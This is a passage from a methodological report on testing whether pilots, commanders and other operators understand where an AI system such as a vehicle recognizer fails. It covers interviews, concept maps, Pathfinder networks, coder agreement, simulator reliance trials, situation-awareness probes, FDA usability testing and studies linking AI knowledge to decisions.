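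The form of the answer also limits which errors a tester can find. Schrills and Franke note that a list of concepts can reveal missing and irrelevant ones, and that links without arrowheads reveal some of the wrong connections. Finding all three kinds of error requires directed links. They propose a way to collect directed links without a drawing. People watch a mock medical AI classify patients, then choose if-then rules from a list to describe how they think it works. For example, a participant might choose a rule that if blood glucose is above some level, fatigue makes a diagnosis of diabetes more likely. Because the researchers wrote the mock AI's rules, they can score the answers against those rules instead of an expert's opinion of the system. The paper doesn't test this procedure, and it would be harder to apply to a neural network, which has no hand-written rules to score answers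 against.

An expert's map can also contain much that an operator doesn't need. *What you need to know about a learning robot* (2023) separates what people need to know about a system's design to use it effectively from the rest, which the researchers treat as irrelevant to the user. They then combine experts' and lay users' diagrams to sort the necessary part into what users already know, what they misunderstand and what they lack. Under this approach, Foster would lose no credit for leaving out the recognizer's image compression, and her belief about the warning light would count as a misunderstanding.

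### Similarity ratings, card sorting and Pathfinder

Some methods don't require people to explain anything. In one, a pilot sees two concepts at a time, such as "dusk" and "missed vehicle", and rates how closely related they are. The work grows quickly because *n* concepts make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. UX Magazine's *measuring users mental models* notes that 5 items need 10 comparisons and 15 need 105.

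An algorithm called Pathfinder turns the ratings into a network. It treats closely related concepts as near each other and removes a direct link if there is a shorter route through other concepts. The length of a route with steps *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on up to *dₖ* is

(*d*₁^*r* + *d*₂^*r* + … + *dₖ*^*r*)^(1/*r*)

The researcher chooses *r*, which determines how Pathfinder calculates the length of a route. If *r* is 1, the length is the sum of the steps, and if *r* is infinite, it is the longest single step. Suppose a pilot's ratings put "branches" at a distance of 1 from "blocked view", "blocked view" at 2 from "missed vehicle", and "branches" at 5 from "missed vehicle". The indirect route from "branches" to "missed vehicle" has a length of 3 if *r* is 1 and 2 if *r* is infinite. Both are shorter than 5, so Pathfinder removes the direct link. The remaining links suggest that the pilot connects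 branches with missed vehicles through the blocked view. A tester can then compare her network with an expert's by counting shared links, as with concept maps.

Card sorting takes less time. Each pilot sorts concept cards into piles of related concepts, and researchers record which cards she put together. The share of pilots in a squadron who put two cards in the same pile serves as a similarity rating for those two concepts.

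Both methods suit people who find it hard to put their knowledge into words, but similarity is a crude measure. Foster would rate "blocked view" and "warning light" as closely related because she thinks a blocked view turns on the light. An expert might give them the same rating because a blocked view is dangerous when the light doesn't come on. Hoffman and colleagues warn that card sorting can give sparse data about events and processes, which are most of what a pilot needs to understand about a recognizer. Foster's misconception would be hard to find this way, and a tester would do better to ask her.

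### Agreement between coders

Two people may interpret the same interview response or free drawing differently, so testers usually have two coders work separately on the same statements. Suppose the coders read 100 statements from pilots' interviews and mark each one as a misconception or not. They agree on 85, with both marking 15 as misconceptions and both passing 70. Of the 15 they disagree on, the first coder alone marks 10 as misconceptions and the second alone marks 5.

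The coders agree on 85 percent of the statements, but they would agree on many by chance, since most statements aren't misconceptions. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*)/(1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. The first coder marked 25 percent of the statements and the second 20 percent, so *pₑ* is 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.80, or 0.65. Kappa is therefore 0.20/0.35, or about 0.57. The weighted kappa that Verheyden and colleagues reported for their dashboard test works similarly but gives partial credit for near misses.

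Rare misconceptions can produce a low kappa even when coders nearly always agree. If each coder marks three statements out of 100 and only one is the same, they agree on 96 percent, but kappa is 0.31. The low kappa is useful because it reflects their disagreement about four of the five statements that either of them marked. They should discuss those four, improve the guide and code a fresh batch. A high kappa doesn't prove that the coding is right. If the guide wrongly lists the light as a warning of a blocked view, two careful coders will agree that Foster has no misconception.

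### A catalogue of methods and a matrix of topics

Hoffman and colleagues compiled their catalogue for explainable AI, systems that give users reasons for their outputs. The catalogue includes several quicker exercises besides thinking aloud, interviews, card sorting, diagrams and prediction tasks. The examples in this table apply these quicker exercises to the recognizer.

| Method | What a pilot might do | Main weakness |
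|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbor | Choose which of four diagrams best matches her own idea of how it works | People overestimate how well they understand complex systems |
| Teach-back | Explain to a new pilot when not to rely on it | The explanation takes time to transcribe and code |
| Glitch detector | Find the mistakes in a written account of how it works | Someone has to plant suitable mistakes |
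| ShadowBox Lite | List what is good and bad about an explanation, then compare her list with an expert's | It may not bring out the whole mental model |

The glitch detector could quickly reveal Foster's mistaken belief. A tester would give her an account that includes the sentence "The warning light comes on when branches block the view" and see whether she objects. She might still defend her belief if challenged, perhaps by saying the light on her aircraft must have been broken. Hoffman and colleagues call such arguments "knowledge shields" because people use them to protect an oversimplified understanding.

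The catalogue gives more guidance on how to ask questions than on which topics to cover. It does list questions that prompt people to seek explanations, including how to avoid a system's failure modes and what to do when it gets something wrong. The mental model matrix of Joseph Borders, Gary Klein and Ron Besuijen makes these topics a standard part of the interview. According to ShadowBox Training's *Introducing the Mental Model Matrix*, they first defined a mental model as someone's understanding of how something works. A field study of eight petrochemical panel operators, who run complex plants from control rooms, led them to add the ways a system fails, workarounds and confusions.

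Here are some questions that a tester could write from the matrix.

| Part of the matrix | For the pilot | For the commander |
|---|---|---|
| How the system works | What does the recognizer need to see before it raises an alert? | What did the testers measure before approving it? |
| How it fails | When does an empty display tell you nothing? | Which of tomorrow's routes would leave crews without a reliable warning? |
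| Workarounds | What do you do when you can't rely on it? | What other lookout can you give those crews? |
| Confusions | What do new pilots usually get wrong about it? | Which figures in the test report could mislead you? |

Workarounds deserve attention because people often develop them before they can explain the underlying problem. A pilot who circles a wood to look in from the side has probably noticed that the camera can't see through the canopy. A workaround can also expose a false belief. If Evans waits for the evening to cool the ground so that engines will stand out, she is making the recognizer's job harder. The evidence for the matrix is thin, since it comes from eight people in another industry whose equipment may have little in common with a learned model. But it takes almost no effort to use as a checklist, and a tester who asks only how a system works will miss much of what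 an operator needs to know.

### Chatbots and agents

Researchers who study AI users have not settled on a standard method. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a 2026 review by Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, covers 88 studies that elicited people's mental models of AI systems. It found that some studies evaluate what people understand about a specific system, while others explore popular ideas about a whole class of technology. The choice of method depended more on the type of system and the habits of each research community than on any theory of mental models. A military service that borrows a questionnaire from this literature should check which of the two purposes it served, because a study of what people think chatbots are like won't show whether a staff officer understands the one she uses.

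The review also found that some people use analogies or describe the AI as if it were human, as well as describing what it does and how it works inside. An officer might say that a language model is "like a keen new lieutenant". A coder scoring the interview can't simply mark that wrong, so the interviewer should ask what she expects the model to do as a result. If she expects it to tell her when a document doesn't contain the answer, as a good lieutenant would, a tester can check whether it does.

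In September 2026, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues proposed a workshop on these problems for a 2027 conference. They group current methods into four families: talk led by the researcher, talk led by the participant, structured judgments such as prediction tests, and objects such as drawings or sorted cards. Each family assumes something different about what a mental model is, so results are hard to compare. One question they leave open is how to study a mental model that keeps changing as someone uses the system.

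Users can have dangerous misconceptions about what a coding agent can read. Programmers use a file called .gitignore to list files that their version-control software should leave out of its records. A user who wrongly assumes that the agent can't read those files may send sensitive data to an outside company. Questions about accuracy would never uncover this belief, so interviewers also need to ask users what they think the agent can read, where it sends information and what it can do without permission. In one simple exercise, a staff officer would draw where she thinks a document goes after she gives it to the agent.

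### What the results are good for

People can't always explain what they know. A pilot who always slows down near trees but can't say why may be safer than one who draws an excellent diagram. Hoffman and colleagues accept that people have this difficulty, but argue that they can describe much of their understanding if an interviewer guides them. They cite a 1984 study by Berry and Broadbent in which people could control a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. They also cite work by St-Cyr and Burns (2002) in which better diagrams weren't associated with better predictions. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) argues that how people play a game with an AI can reveal their mental models, in addition to what they consciously report.

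An interview can also create the beliefs it records. If someone asks Evans how heat gets through a thick canopy, she may start to doubt her theory or invent a new one to satisfy the interviewer. The research that Hoffman and colleagues review shows that explaining something improves people's understanding of it, which helps training but complicates measurement. Asking open questions before specific ones helps, as does running any prediction test before the interview. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, also see promise in following prediction tasks with interviews. The tester can then ask about the wrong predictions and a few of the right ones, since some people predict correctly from a false rule.

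Coding the interviews is also slow. At 150 words a minute, twelve half-hour interviews produce about 54,000 words, and two people have to read them. The expert may be wrong, as with the fog that Grant included and the expert forgot. Experts also disagree with one another, so a pilot's score may depend on whose map the tester used.

These are strong reasons not to pass or fail anyone on an interview or a concept map, but they matter much less if the purpose is to find misconceptions and write better test questions. Klein argues that teaching cognitive skills requires diagnosing flaws in the learner's existing mental model, rather than gaps in knowledge. An incomplete account can still be useful for these purposes, and a tester can check a disputed link by running the system. If Grant is right about fog, the answer key should include that point.

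Foster's interview could supply a multiple-choice question for the whole squadron: "Mud covers the camera lens in flight. What changes on the display?" One wrong option would be "The warning light comes on." The answers would show how many pilots share her belief, which her interview alone can't show.

Hoffman and colleagues suggest that 10 to 12 representative participants are enough for an elicitation study. If a share *s* of all pilots hold a misconception, and interviewing one of them always reveals it, the chance that *n* interviews reveal it at least once is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*. With twelve interviews, that chance is 93 percent if one pilot in five holds the misconception, but only 46 percent if one in twenty does. Testers can look for rarer misconceptions by interviewing pilots who gave unusual answers on earlier tests.

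## Inferring understanding from behaviour in simulators and field trials

Simulator and field trials can reveal when an operator knows a system's limits but doesn't apply that knowledge, because testers watch what she does with the system's output instead of asking her about it. For example, a pilot may explain in an interview that branches block the recognizer's camera, then fly over a wood an hour later and take the empty display to mean that nobody is there. She has the right belief but doesn't use it while she is navigating, talking on the radio and watching for power lines.

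### Flying on both sides of the boundary

In the basic design, an operator crosses the capability boundary several times without being told. The pilot flies a simulated route over fields and forest. Before each stretch she chooses whether to rely on the recognizer alone or to add a search by eye, which slows her down. If she understands the recognizer, she should rely on it over the fields and much less over the forest.

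The search has to cost something. If it were free, a pilot who knew nothing about the recognizer would search everywhere, and if it were very expensive, a pilot who knew everything about it would never search. Suppose half the stretches contain a vehicle, missing one costs 20 points, and a search by eye always finds it. If the recognizer finds a share *p* of vehicles, relying on it loses an average of

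0.5 × (1 − *p*) × 20 = 10(1 − *p*)

points per stretch. For a recognizer that finds 95 percent of vehicles over open ground and 40 percent over forest, that is 0.5 points and 6 points. Any price between those two figures makes relying the better choice over the fields and searching the better choice over the forest. The table shows how two invented pilots, Hayes and Ingram, would do at a price of 3 points, with equal numbers of stretches over each kind of ground.

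| Pilot | Relies over open ground | Relies over forest | Average loss per stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes | 90% | 85% | 3.15 |
| Ingram | 90% | 30% | 2.33 |
| Someone who always searches | 0% | 0% | 3.00 |
| Someone who always chooses correctly | 100% | 0% | 1.75 |

Hayes and Ingram behave identically over open ground, so a trial held only there would show no difference between them. Ingram's reliance drops by 60 points over forest, while Hayes's drops by 5. Hayes would lose slightly fewer points by ignoring the recognizer altogether.

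If each pilot flew 20 stretches over each kind of ground, the 95 percent interval for the drop would be about 30 to 77 points for Ingram and −17 to 27 points for Hayes. That would be enough to show that Ingram treats the two kinds of ground differently, but it wouldn't rule out that Hayes does too.

If vehicles are more common over forest, a pilot may search there for that reason alone, which would spoil the result. Feedback during the flight would also spoil it, as in a prediction test. Testers should also have crews fly some stretches without the recognizer. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) presents original studies in which bad AI predictions tended to make experts perform worse. A crew that finds fewer vehicles over forest with the recognizer than without it is relying on it too much, whatever the crew's overall score.

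Field trials add glare, vibration and fatigue, which simulators reproduce imperfectly. They also cost far more per stretch, and testers have to park real vehicles under trees to know what the crew should have found. A sensible compromise is to run most trials in a simulator, then check in flight that crews behave in much the same way.

Commanders make fewer decisions than operators, so trials of commanders give weaker evidence. A commander might review ten flight plans, five of them mostly over forest, and have five spare observers to assign, at most one per plan. Even if she assigned them at random, at least four would go to the forest plans about one time in ten. Testers would need to see her decisions on more plans, or ask for her reasons, before concluding that she knew where the recognizer fails.

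### Other reasons for the same choice

Ingram behaves like a pilot who understands the recognizer, but her behavior could have other causes. Flying low among trees may leave her too busy to look at the display. Squadron orders may require a search over woods. She may habitually search whenever she flies below 100 meters, and the forest stretches may happen to be the low ones. Or she may follow a rule that happens to work, such as distrusting the recognizer against anything green.

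Changing the route removes some of these explanations. Testers can keep flying height and difficulty the same on both sides, include a green meadow and a brown autumn wood, and add camouflage netting, which the squadron's orders may not mention. They can also change the recognizer and tell crews that the new version works through trees but fails over snow. A pilot who acts on her beliefs about the system should then search in different places, while one who acts from habit will carry on as before.

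Reliance outside the boundary is just as ambiguous. Hayes may think the recognizer works over forest, or she may know that it doesn't and have orders to keep up with a convoy. *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives an example of people knowingly ignoring a warning. Several people testing a blood glucose meter skipped the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger. They said, "that's just not how I do it," although they had read the warning and already knew what a lesson about infection would have taught them.

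### Linking records from the same person and mission

To deal with this ambiguity, the Pentagon's April 2024 testing guide recommends linking data on behavior with survey answers and interviews from the same person on the same mission. The guide isn't binding, but following this advice takes little work if testers plan for it, since they mainly need to label every record with the person and the flight.

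Squadron averages can't replace records that link each pilot's interview answers to her choices. If 60 percent of pilots search by eye over forest and 60 percent say in interviews that the recognizer fails there, these could be the same pilots. But the overlap could also be as low as 20 percent of the squadron. In that case, most of the pilots who search by eye have some other reason.

| What the pilot did over forest | What she said afterward | Likely explanation |
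|---|---|---|
| Relied on the recognizer | The camera sees through leaves | A false belief, which a lesson may correct |
| Relied on the recognizer | It misses vehicles there, but I had no time to search | Workload or orders, which her commander can change |
| Searched by eye | It misses vehicles there | She understands this limit |
| Searched by eye | Orders require it, but the recognizer works fine there | A false belief, hidden by the orders |

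A trial that measured only behavior would miss the pilot in the last row. She will act correctly over woods until her orders change, but she may make a mistake over netting even under the current orders.

As with prediction tests, the flight should come before the interview. When behaviour and interview answers conflict, either can be wrong. The FDA notes that people can make several errors with a device and report no problems afterward because they didn't notice them. Others make no errors but mention something confusing that could easily have caused one. The agency therefore wants interviews to be added to observation and never to replace it.

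The Pentagon guide also advises testing ordinary crews, not hand-picked ones. Suppose 30 percent of ordinary pilots believe that an empty display over forest means the ground is clear, but only 5 percent of the pilots a squadron would choose to show off a new system believe this. A trial with 12 of the chosen pilots has a 54 percent chance of including nobody with the false belief, compared with about 1 percent for a trial with 12 ordinary pilots. A squadron has reason to send its best people to a trial that outsiders will watch, so testers should draw the names themselves.

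Surveys are the weakest of the three sources. Defense testers use one called the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), in which people rate their agreement with nine short statements about a system. Some statements concern how well the system performs, and others concern how well the respondent understands it, including its limitations. A high score doesn't establish that she understands those limitations, because nobody checks the ratings against correct answers. Foster, the pilot who thinks a warning light comes on when branches block the camera, would sincerely agree that she understands the recognizer's limitations. A more careful pilot who has wondered how snow affects the recognizer might give herself a lower rating.

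TOAST can still be useful when a pilot's answers are linked to a record of her behaviour. A pilot who rates her understanding highly but relies on the recognizer over forest probably doesn't realize she is mistaken, so she is unlikely to ask for help. If a pilot reports little trust but relies on the recognizer everywhere, testers should ask whether she had any choice.

### Freezing the simulator

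Hayes may also have relied on the recognizer because she didn't notice that the fields had ended. That would be a lapse in situation awareness, and a lesson about cameras and branches wouldn't help.

Two established methods test situation awareness by asking operators questions during a simulated mission. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Mica Endsley introduced in 1988, stops the simulation at random moments and hides the displays. Testers then ask the operator about the situation and score the share of correct answers. The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the simulation running. Testers signal that a question is waiting, the operator accepts it when she has a moment, and they measure how long she takes to answer correctly. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) cites meta-analyses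 in which both methods were reliable and predicted performance about equally well.

The questions follow Endsley's three-level model: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Most questions are about the aircraft and its surroundings. Questions about the system's limits belong mainly to the second and third levels.

| Question during a freeze | Level | Does it test knowledge of the system's limits? |
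|---|---|---|
| How high are you? | Perception | No |
| What kind of ground is ahead? | Perception | No |
| If a vehicle were parked ahead, would the recognizer probably show it? | Understanding | Yes |
| When will you next need someone to search by eye? | Projection | Yes |

The second and third questions work best as a pair, because without the second a tester couldn't tell a faulty mental model of the recognizer from a mistake about the terrain. A pilot who says there is forest ahead and expects the recognizer to show a vehicle there has a faulty mental model. If another pilot expects the same but thinks there are fields ahead, her answer about the recognizer follows sensibly from her mistake about the terrain.

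Asking about the recognizer also makes the pilot think about it. After testers freeze the simulator once over a wood to question her, she may search over every wood for the rest of the flight. To avoid this, testers can ask the questions at the end of a session, or measure reliance on one flight and ask the questions on another.

Good answers make good decisions more likely but don't guarantee them, so Green and colleagues advise against inferring awareness from performance alone. Automation can also weaken awareness. In an experiment by Endsley that Green and colleagues describe, operators understood the situation less well under full automation than when they did some or all of the task themselves.

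Questionnaires are also a poor substitute here. The best known, the Situational Awareness Rating Technique, predicts mission performance only weakly, and critics argue that it mostly measures how hard someone is working. Green and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis suggesting that the technique doesn't predict scores on objective questions like those in SAGAT. Military testers still use surveys a great deal because surveys don't interrupt a mission.

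Writing good questions takes considerable work because testers must first interview experts about the goals and decisions of each job. Testers also cannot freeze a real helicopter in flight to ask the questions. Green and colleagues suggest running a simulator session alongside a field test, or a separate exercise of less than a day in which some crews pause to answer questions.

They also propose a method that needs no pause, though nobody has validated it yet. Units in combat already answer specific questions from their commander, such as whether vehicles are hiding in a certain wood. In a test, people who know what is there can score these reports for accuracy, completeness and speed. The wording could also show how well a crew understands the recognizer's limits. A crew that sees an empty display and radios "no vehicles in the wood" is claiming more than it knows. "Nothing on the display,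 but we couldn't see under the trees" is a better report, even if the wood turns out to be empty.

### How the pattern of errors affects what people learn

Some capability boundaries are much easier to learn than others. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) used a game to study this. Their work predates today's language models, but the design remains a clear example of measuring understanding through reliance.

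Players decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with a recommendation for each object from an AI called Marvin. A player could accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button that gave the correct answer but earned nothing. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. By the threshold formula given earlier, accepting is worthwhile only when Marvin's chance of being right is above 16/(4 + 16), or 80 percent. The rule for which objects were defective was random, so players couldn't learn to do the job themselves and could earn a high score only by learning when Marvin failed.

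The researchers varied what they called the error boundary, which separates the cases an AI gets right from those it gets wrong. A boundary is parsimonious if a short description covers it. Players scored higher with a boundary like "Marvin fails on red squares" than with a longer one like "Marvin fails on red squares and on small circles". Their scores generally fell as the objects gained more visible features, because each mistake had more possible explanations.

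They also did better when the boundary was not stochastic, meaning that the features they could see separated all of Marvin's errors from its successes. If Marvin gets one small circle in ten right, a player can't learn a rule without exceptions. A boundary can look random because the person can't see the feature behind it, such as a contrast value that only the recognizer's software can measure.

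One player learned Marvin's pattern of errors in stages. Marvin failed on all small circles, whatever their color. The player first learned to reject its advice on small red circles but kept accepting it on small blue ones. She then learned about the blue ones, made a mistake on a red one, and finally treated all small circles alike. She made most of her mistakes before round 45. Bansal and colleagues call her early rule over-fitted because it left out cases where Marvin failed. A rule of rejecting Marvin's advice on every small object would have been over-generalized.

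Testers can check whether operators generalize too little or too much from known failures by adding cases that share only some features with those failures. A pilot who once saw the recognizer miss a truck under pines may distrust it over pines but wrongly trust it over oaks. Another may distrust it even over hedges and tall crops, where it works well. Both pilots would get perfect scores in a trial with only dense forest and bare fields.

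The game was easier to learn from than most military jobs. Players got feedback after every round, whereas the pilot may never find out about a vehicle that the recognizer missed. Each condition had only 25 online workers, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. That may be reasonable for a crowdwork study, but a squadron can't exclude its lowest scorers in the same way.

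*Navigating AI Errors*, a July 2026 paper from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's annual meeting, revisits the question and notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors. There is still no well-established way to predict from a list of a system's failures how long crews will take to learn them, so testers have to find out for each system.

### How medical device makers test their users

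Medical device makers have a more settled procedure than the military for finding out whether people can use a product safely. It begins with a use-related risk analysis, which lists each task a user performs, the errors that could occur, the harm they could cause and the measures meant to prevent them. A task is critical if doing it wrongly or not at all could cause serious harm. The FDA puts severity ahead of probability when identifying critical tasks, because nobody can reliably estimate how likely a use error is before watching people use the device.

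For the recognizer, one critical task would be deciding what an empty display over forest means. The error is treating the ground as clear, and the harm is the crew flying into range of a missile. One preventive measure would be to turn the display gray wherever trees block the camera.

The manufacturer then tests the final design in simulated use, and the test must include every critical task. Participants should resemble the real users and have the same training. The test should take place between an hour and several days after the training, because people forget. Participants must not think aloud, since users don't do that in normal use. Observers record errors, confusion and "close calls", in which someone makes a mistake but recovers before it does harm.

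Some critical knowledge doesn't show in behaviour. A nurse may need to know that a device is dangerous in an oxygen-rich room, but a tester can't safely fill a room with oxygen, and saying that the room is full of oxygen would give away the answer. For these cases the FDA recommends knowledge tasks, which are neutral, open-ended questions about the information users need. Military operators need plenty of this kind of knowledge too. If nobody has tested the recognizer over snow, a simulator can't show how it performs there, but a tester can ask the pilot what she would expect from it on a winter flight, and why.

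This procedure mainly tests the product. When participants make a dangerous error, the manufacturer has to find the cause and, if possible, change the design. Warnings and training are the last remedies to consider because they depend on memory, and the FDA doesn't accept a promise of more training without data showing that it works. A military service that followed this approach would respond to a squadron's mistakes over forest by asking for the gray display before asking for a longer course.

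The FDA changed its rules on human factors paperwork in 2026, and manufacturers now use a flowchart to decide how much to submit. *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (Lenz, 2026) explains that a submission for a device with critical tasks no longer automatically has to include new test results. The manufacturer can argue that they aren't necessary, based on the interface's history of use, its complexity and the existing safeguards. Lenz expects reviewers to ask for the results in many cases anyway.

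One of the agency's examples shows how this system can leave boundary awareness unexamined. In a July town hall on FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), officials described software that detects lesions in the digestive tract. Its maker improves the detection algorithm but leaves the interface alone, so it has to submit only a summary and a short statement that the change doesn't affect how people use the device. Yet what a doctor has learned about which lesions the old version tends to miss may not apply to the new one. The category covers only what the manufacturer sends to the agency, so a careful company could still test whether doctors understand the new version's limits.

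### What 15 users can reveal

The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. Groups are distinct if they perform different tasks or differ in ways that would affect how they use the device, so pilots and commanders would need at least 15 each. The agency revised the guidance in August 2026, but the minimum appears to stand. Research Collective, a consultancy, lists the changes as updated definitions, a revised section on documentation and the removal of a sample report outline. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) also describes the core expectations for validation testing as unchanged.

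The formula given earlier for finding misconceptions in interviews applies here too. If a problem affects 10 percent of people, the chance that at least one of 15 randomly chosen participants has it is 1 − 0.9^15, or about 79 percent.

| Share of users with the problem | Chance of seeing it at least once among 15 | Participants needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | 14 |
| 10% | 79% | 29 |
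| 5% | 54% | 59 |
| 1% | 14% | 299 |

The agency supports its minimum with a 2003 study by Faulkner, who tested 60 people on one piece of software. Samples of 15 found an average of 97 percent of the known problems, and never less than 90 percent. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 79 percent, because they measure the share of all known problems that a sample found, and many of those problems were presumably common. The list of known problems also left out any that none of the 60 people ran into.

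The formula is also optimistic because it assumes that anyone prone to an error will make it during the session. A pilot who trusts the display over forest may happen to search by eye that day. The FDA says the assumptions behind such calculations don't match the real world. It treats 15 participants as a practical minimum for finding design faults, with more needed for some types of device.

Fifteen pilots are too few to estimate how common an error is. If none of them trusts the display when it is empty over forest, the 95 percent Wilson interval for the share of all pilots who would do so runs from 0 to about 20 percent. In a force of 400, as many as 80 pilots could make the error. The agency doesn't set a maximum error rate for these tests. A trial without errors is even weaker evidence about any particular pilot who wasn't in it, so a service that wants to license her to use the recognizer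 will have to test her as well.

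## Whether higher scores go with better decisions

A service that licenses pilots based on their test scores assumes that pilots with higher scores make better decisions in flight. Predictive validity is psychologists' term for how well a score predicts something that matters outside the test, such as how often a pilot searches by eye where the recognizer is unreliable.

### What would justify using a score

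On a test of what an AI system can and cannot do, people who have worked with the system for years should outscore beginners, and scores should rise after a good course on the system. Passing these two checks proves little about the test because they are easy to pass. For example, a quiz about the number of layers in a neural network would separate engineers from novices, and scores would rise after a lecture on layers.

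The harder requirement is that the score predicts decisions better than facts a service already has, such as flight hours or general aptitude. Suppose pilots' scores correlate at 0.35 with the quality of their decisions over forest. Flight hours correlate at 0.60 with the scores and at 0.40 with the decisions, so hours alone are the better predictor. To find out what the score adds, testers can calculate a partial correlation, which removes the part that hours explain:

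(*r*₁ − *r*₂*r*₃)/√((1 − *r*₂²)(1 − *r*₃²))

Here *r*₁ is the correlation between score and decisions, *r*₂ between hours and score, and *r*₃ between hours and decisions. The result is 0.15. Most of the original correlation of 0.35 arose because experienced pilots tend to score well and decide well.

Poor measurement has the opposite effect and hides real links. The correlation a study observes is roughly

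true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the decision measure)

If the true correlation is 0.60, the observed correlation between a quiz with a reliability of 0.40 and a decision measure with a reliability of 0.50 will be only about 0.27. A study with a two-question quiz can easily miss a real link.

### General AI knowledge and spotting aircraft

The largest study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), concerns knowledge of AI in general. It tested 9,016 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The participants were members of the public, not officers.

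Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, labeled as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Two quiz questions tested their knowledge of AI, one of them about the main types of machine learning.

The main measure was how often people switched. In the researchers' statistical model, the chance of switching after AI advice was 22 percent for people with the least knowledge, 25 percent for those with a little more, and 16 percent for those with the most. With a broader index that combined the quiz with familiarity and experience, the figures were 20, 25 and 16 percent. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people who know a lot come closest to relying on it appropriately.

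The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the sample size suggests. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants got both quiz questions fully right, so the top of the knowledge curve is based on very few people. Switching also doesn't necessarily show over-reliance, because someone who is guessing does no worse on average by following advice that is right half the time. Participants got about 53 percent of the practice rounds right, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

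A smaller result is more persuasive. When participants who had done badly in practice switched after AI advice, the switch was an improvement about half the time for those with little AI background and nearly 70 percent of the time for those with a lot. But skill at the task also affected how often people switched. Those who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with perfect practice scores. That gap is about as large as any that AI knowledge produced.

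*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) came closer to testing military personnel by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the survey group in 9.0 percent. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for other differences, the figures were 8.3 and 18.2 percent.

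The cadets also scored about twice as high on the AI quiz, but the researchers' analysis doesn't support crediting their knowledge for their better decisions. Being a cadet cut the odds of following wrong advice by about 60 percent (95 percent interval: 19 to 81). Once the model took account of who was a cadet, the index of AI background had no detectable effect on those odds.

Another difference between the cadets and the public may explain the gap. The cadets took the test in 2025, three years after the public did, and all attended one American institution, whereas the public sample came from nine countries. The cadets also got 77 percent of practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the public, although practice scores didn't predict the mistake either. Kahn and colleagues think military training is a likely cause but say they can't prove it.

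The paper also reports that both groups rejected right advice equally often, in about 45 percent of trials. That figure is hard to interpret because the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet, so a cadet who kept a right answer may have been counted as rejecting right advice. The paper describes the analysis as covering trials in which the AI contradicted the participant. But the analysis has 516 trials, and only about 524 would have had AI advice of any kind (236 cadets, five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four of nine conditions).

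Neither study tested boundary awareness. The algorithm was fictional and its errors were random, so there was no pattern to know.

### Drivers who know what cruise control misses

Research on adaptive cruise control is more useful here because researchers ask drivers about one system's limits and then put them in situations where those limits matter. In *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies*, Gaspar, Carney and colleagues (2020) tested 78 drivers in a simulator for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American charity. They used a four-question quiz to form a "strong" and a "weak" group, then widened the gap by teaching the weak group only how to operate the system and the strong group also, in detail, what it could and couldn't do. Both groups took a longer test before the main drive.

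| | Strong group (39 drivers) | Weak group (39 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about functions answered correctly | 94% | 79% |
| Questions about limits answered correctly | 92% | 47% |
| Had driven with the system before | 18 | 3 |
| Collisions when the system missed something | 3 | 5 |
| Left the system on behind a slow vehicle it had detected | 9 | 16 |

In three events, the cruise control failed to respond to something ahead: a slow motorcycle, a work zone and a vehicle at the edge of its lane. Among drivers who switched the system off, those with higher test scores tended to do so sooner, with correlations of 0.31 to 0.36. When the system responded to a slow vehicle, scores and switch-off times were unrelated. This pattern is encouraging, since knowing a system's limits should matter most when the system reaches them.

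A correlation of 0.35 is modest. If scores and reaction times both follow a normal distribution, about 61 percent of drivers in the top half for knowledge will also be in the top half for speed, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated. A service could reasonably use such a score to choose who needs another lesson, but the score would predict an individual driver's behavior poorly.

The figure for ordinary drivers may well be lower, because the researchers excluded 91 of the 231 people who took the first quiz for having middling scores, and comparing only the extremes tends to inflate a correlation. Prior experience is another possible explanation, since six times as many people in the strong group had driven with the system. The strong group was also more likely to switch off cruise control that was working, which suggests that some of its advantage came from general caution. There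 were only eight collisions, which is too few to compare between the groups.

Knowledge may affect attention as well as reactions. *Advanced vehicle technology* also analyzed 78 simulator drivers, probably the same ones, and found that those with more accurate mental models looked at the road ahead more often early in normal driving. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) found that drivers' mental models influenced how they reacted when the system failed, but their trust in it did not. This supports testing people's beliefs instead of their trust.

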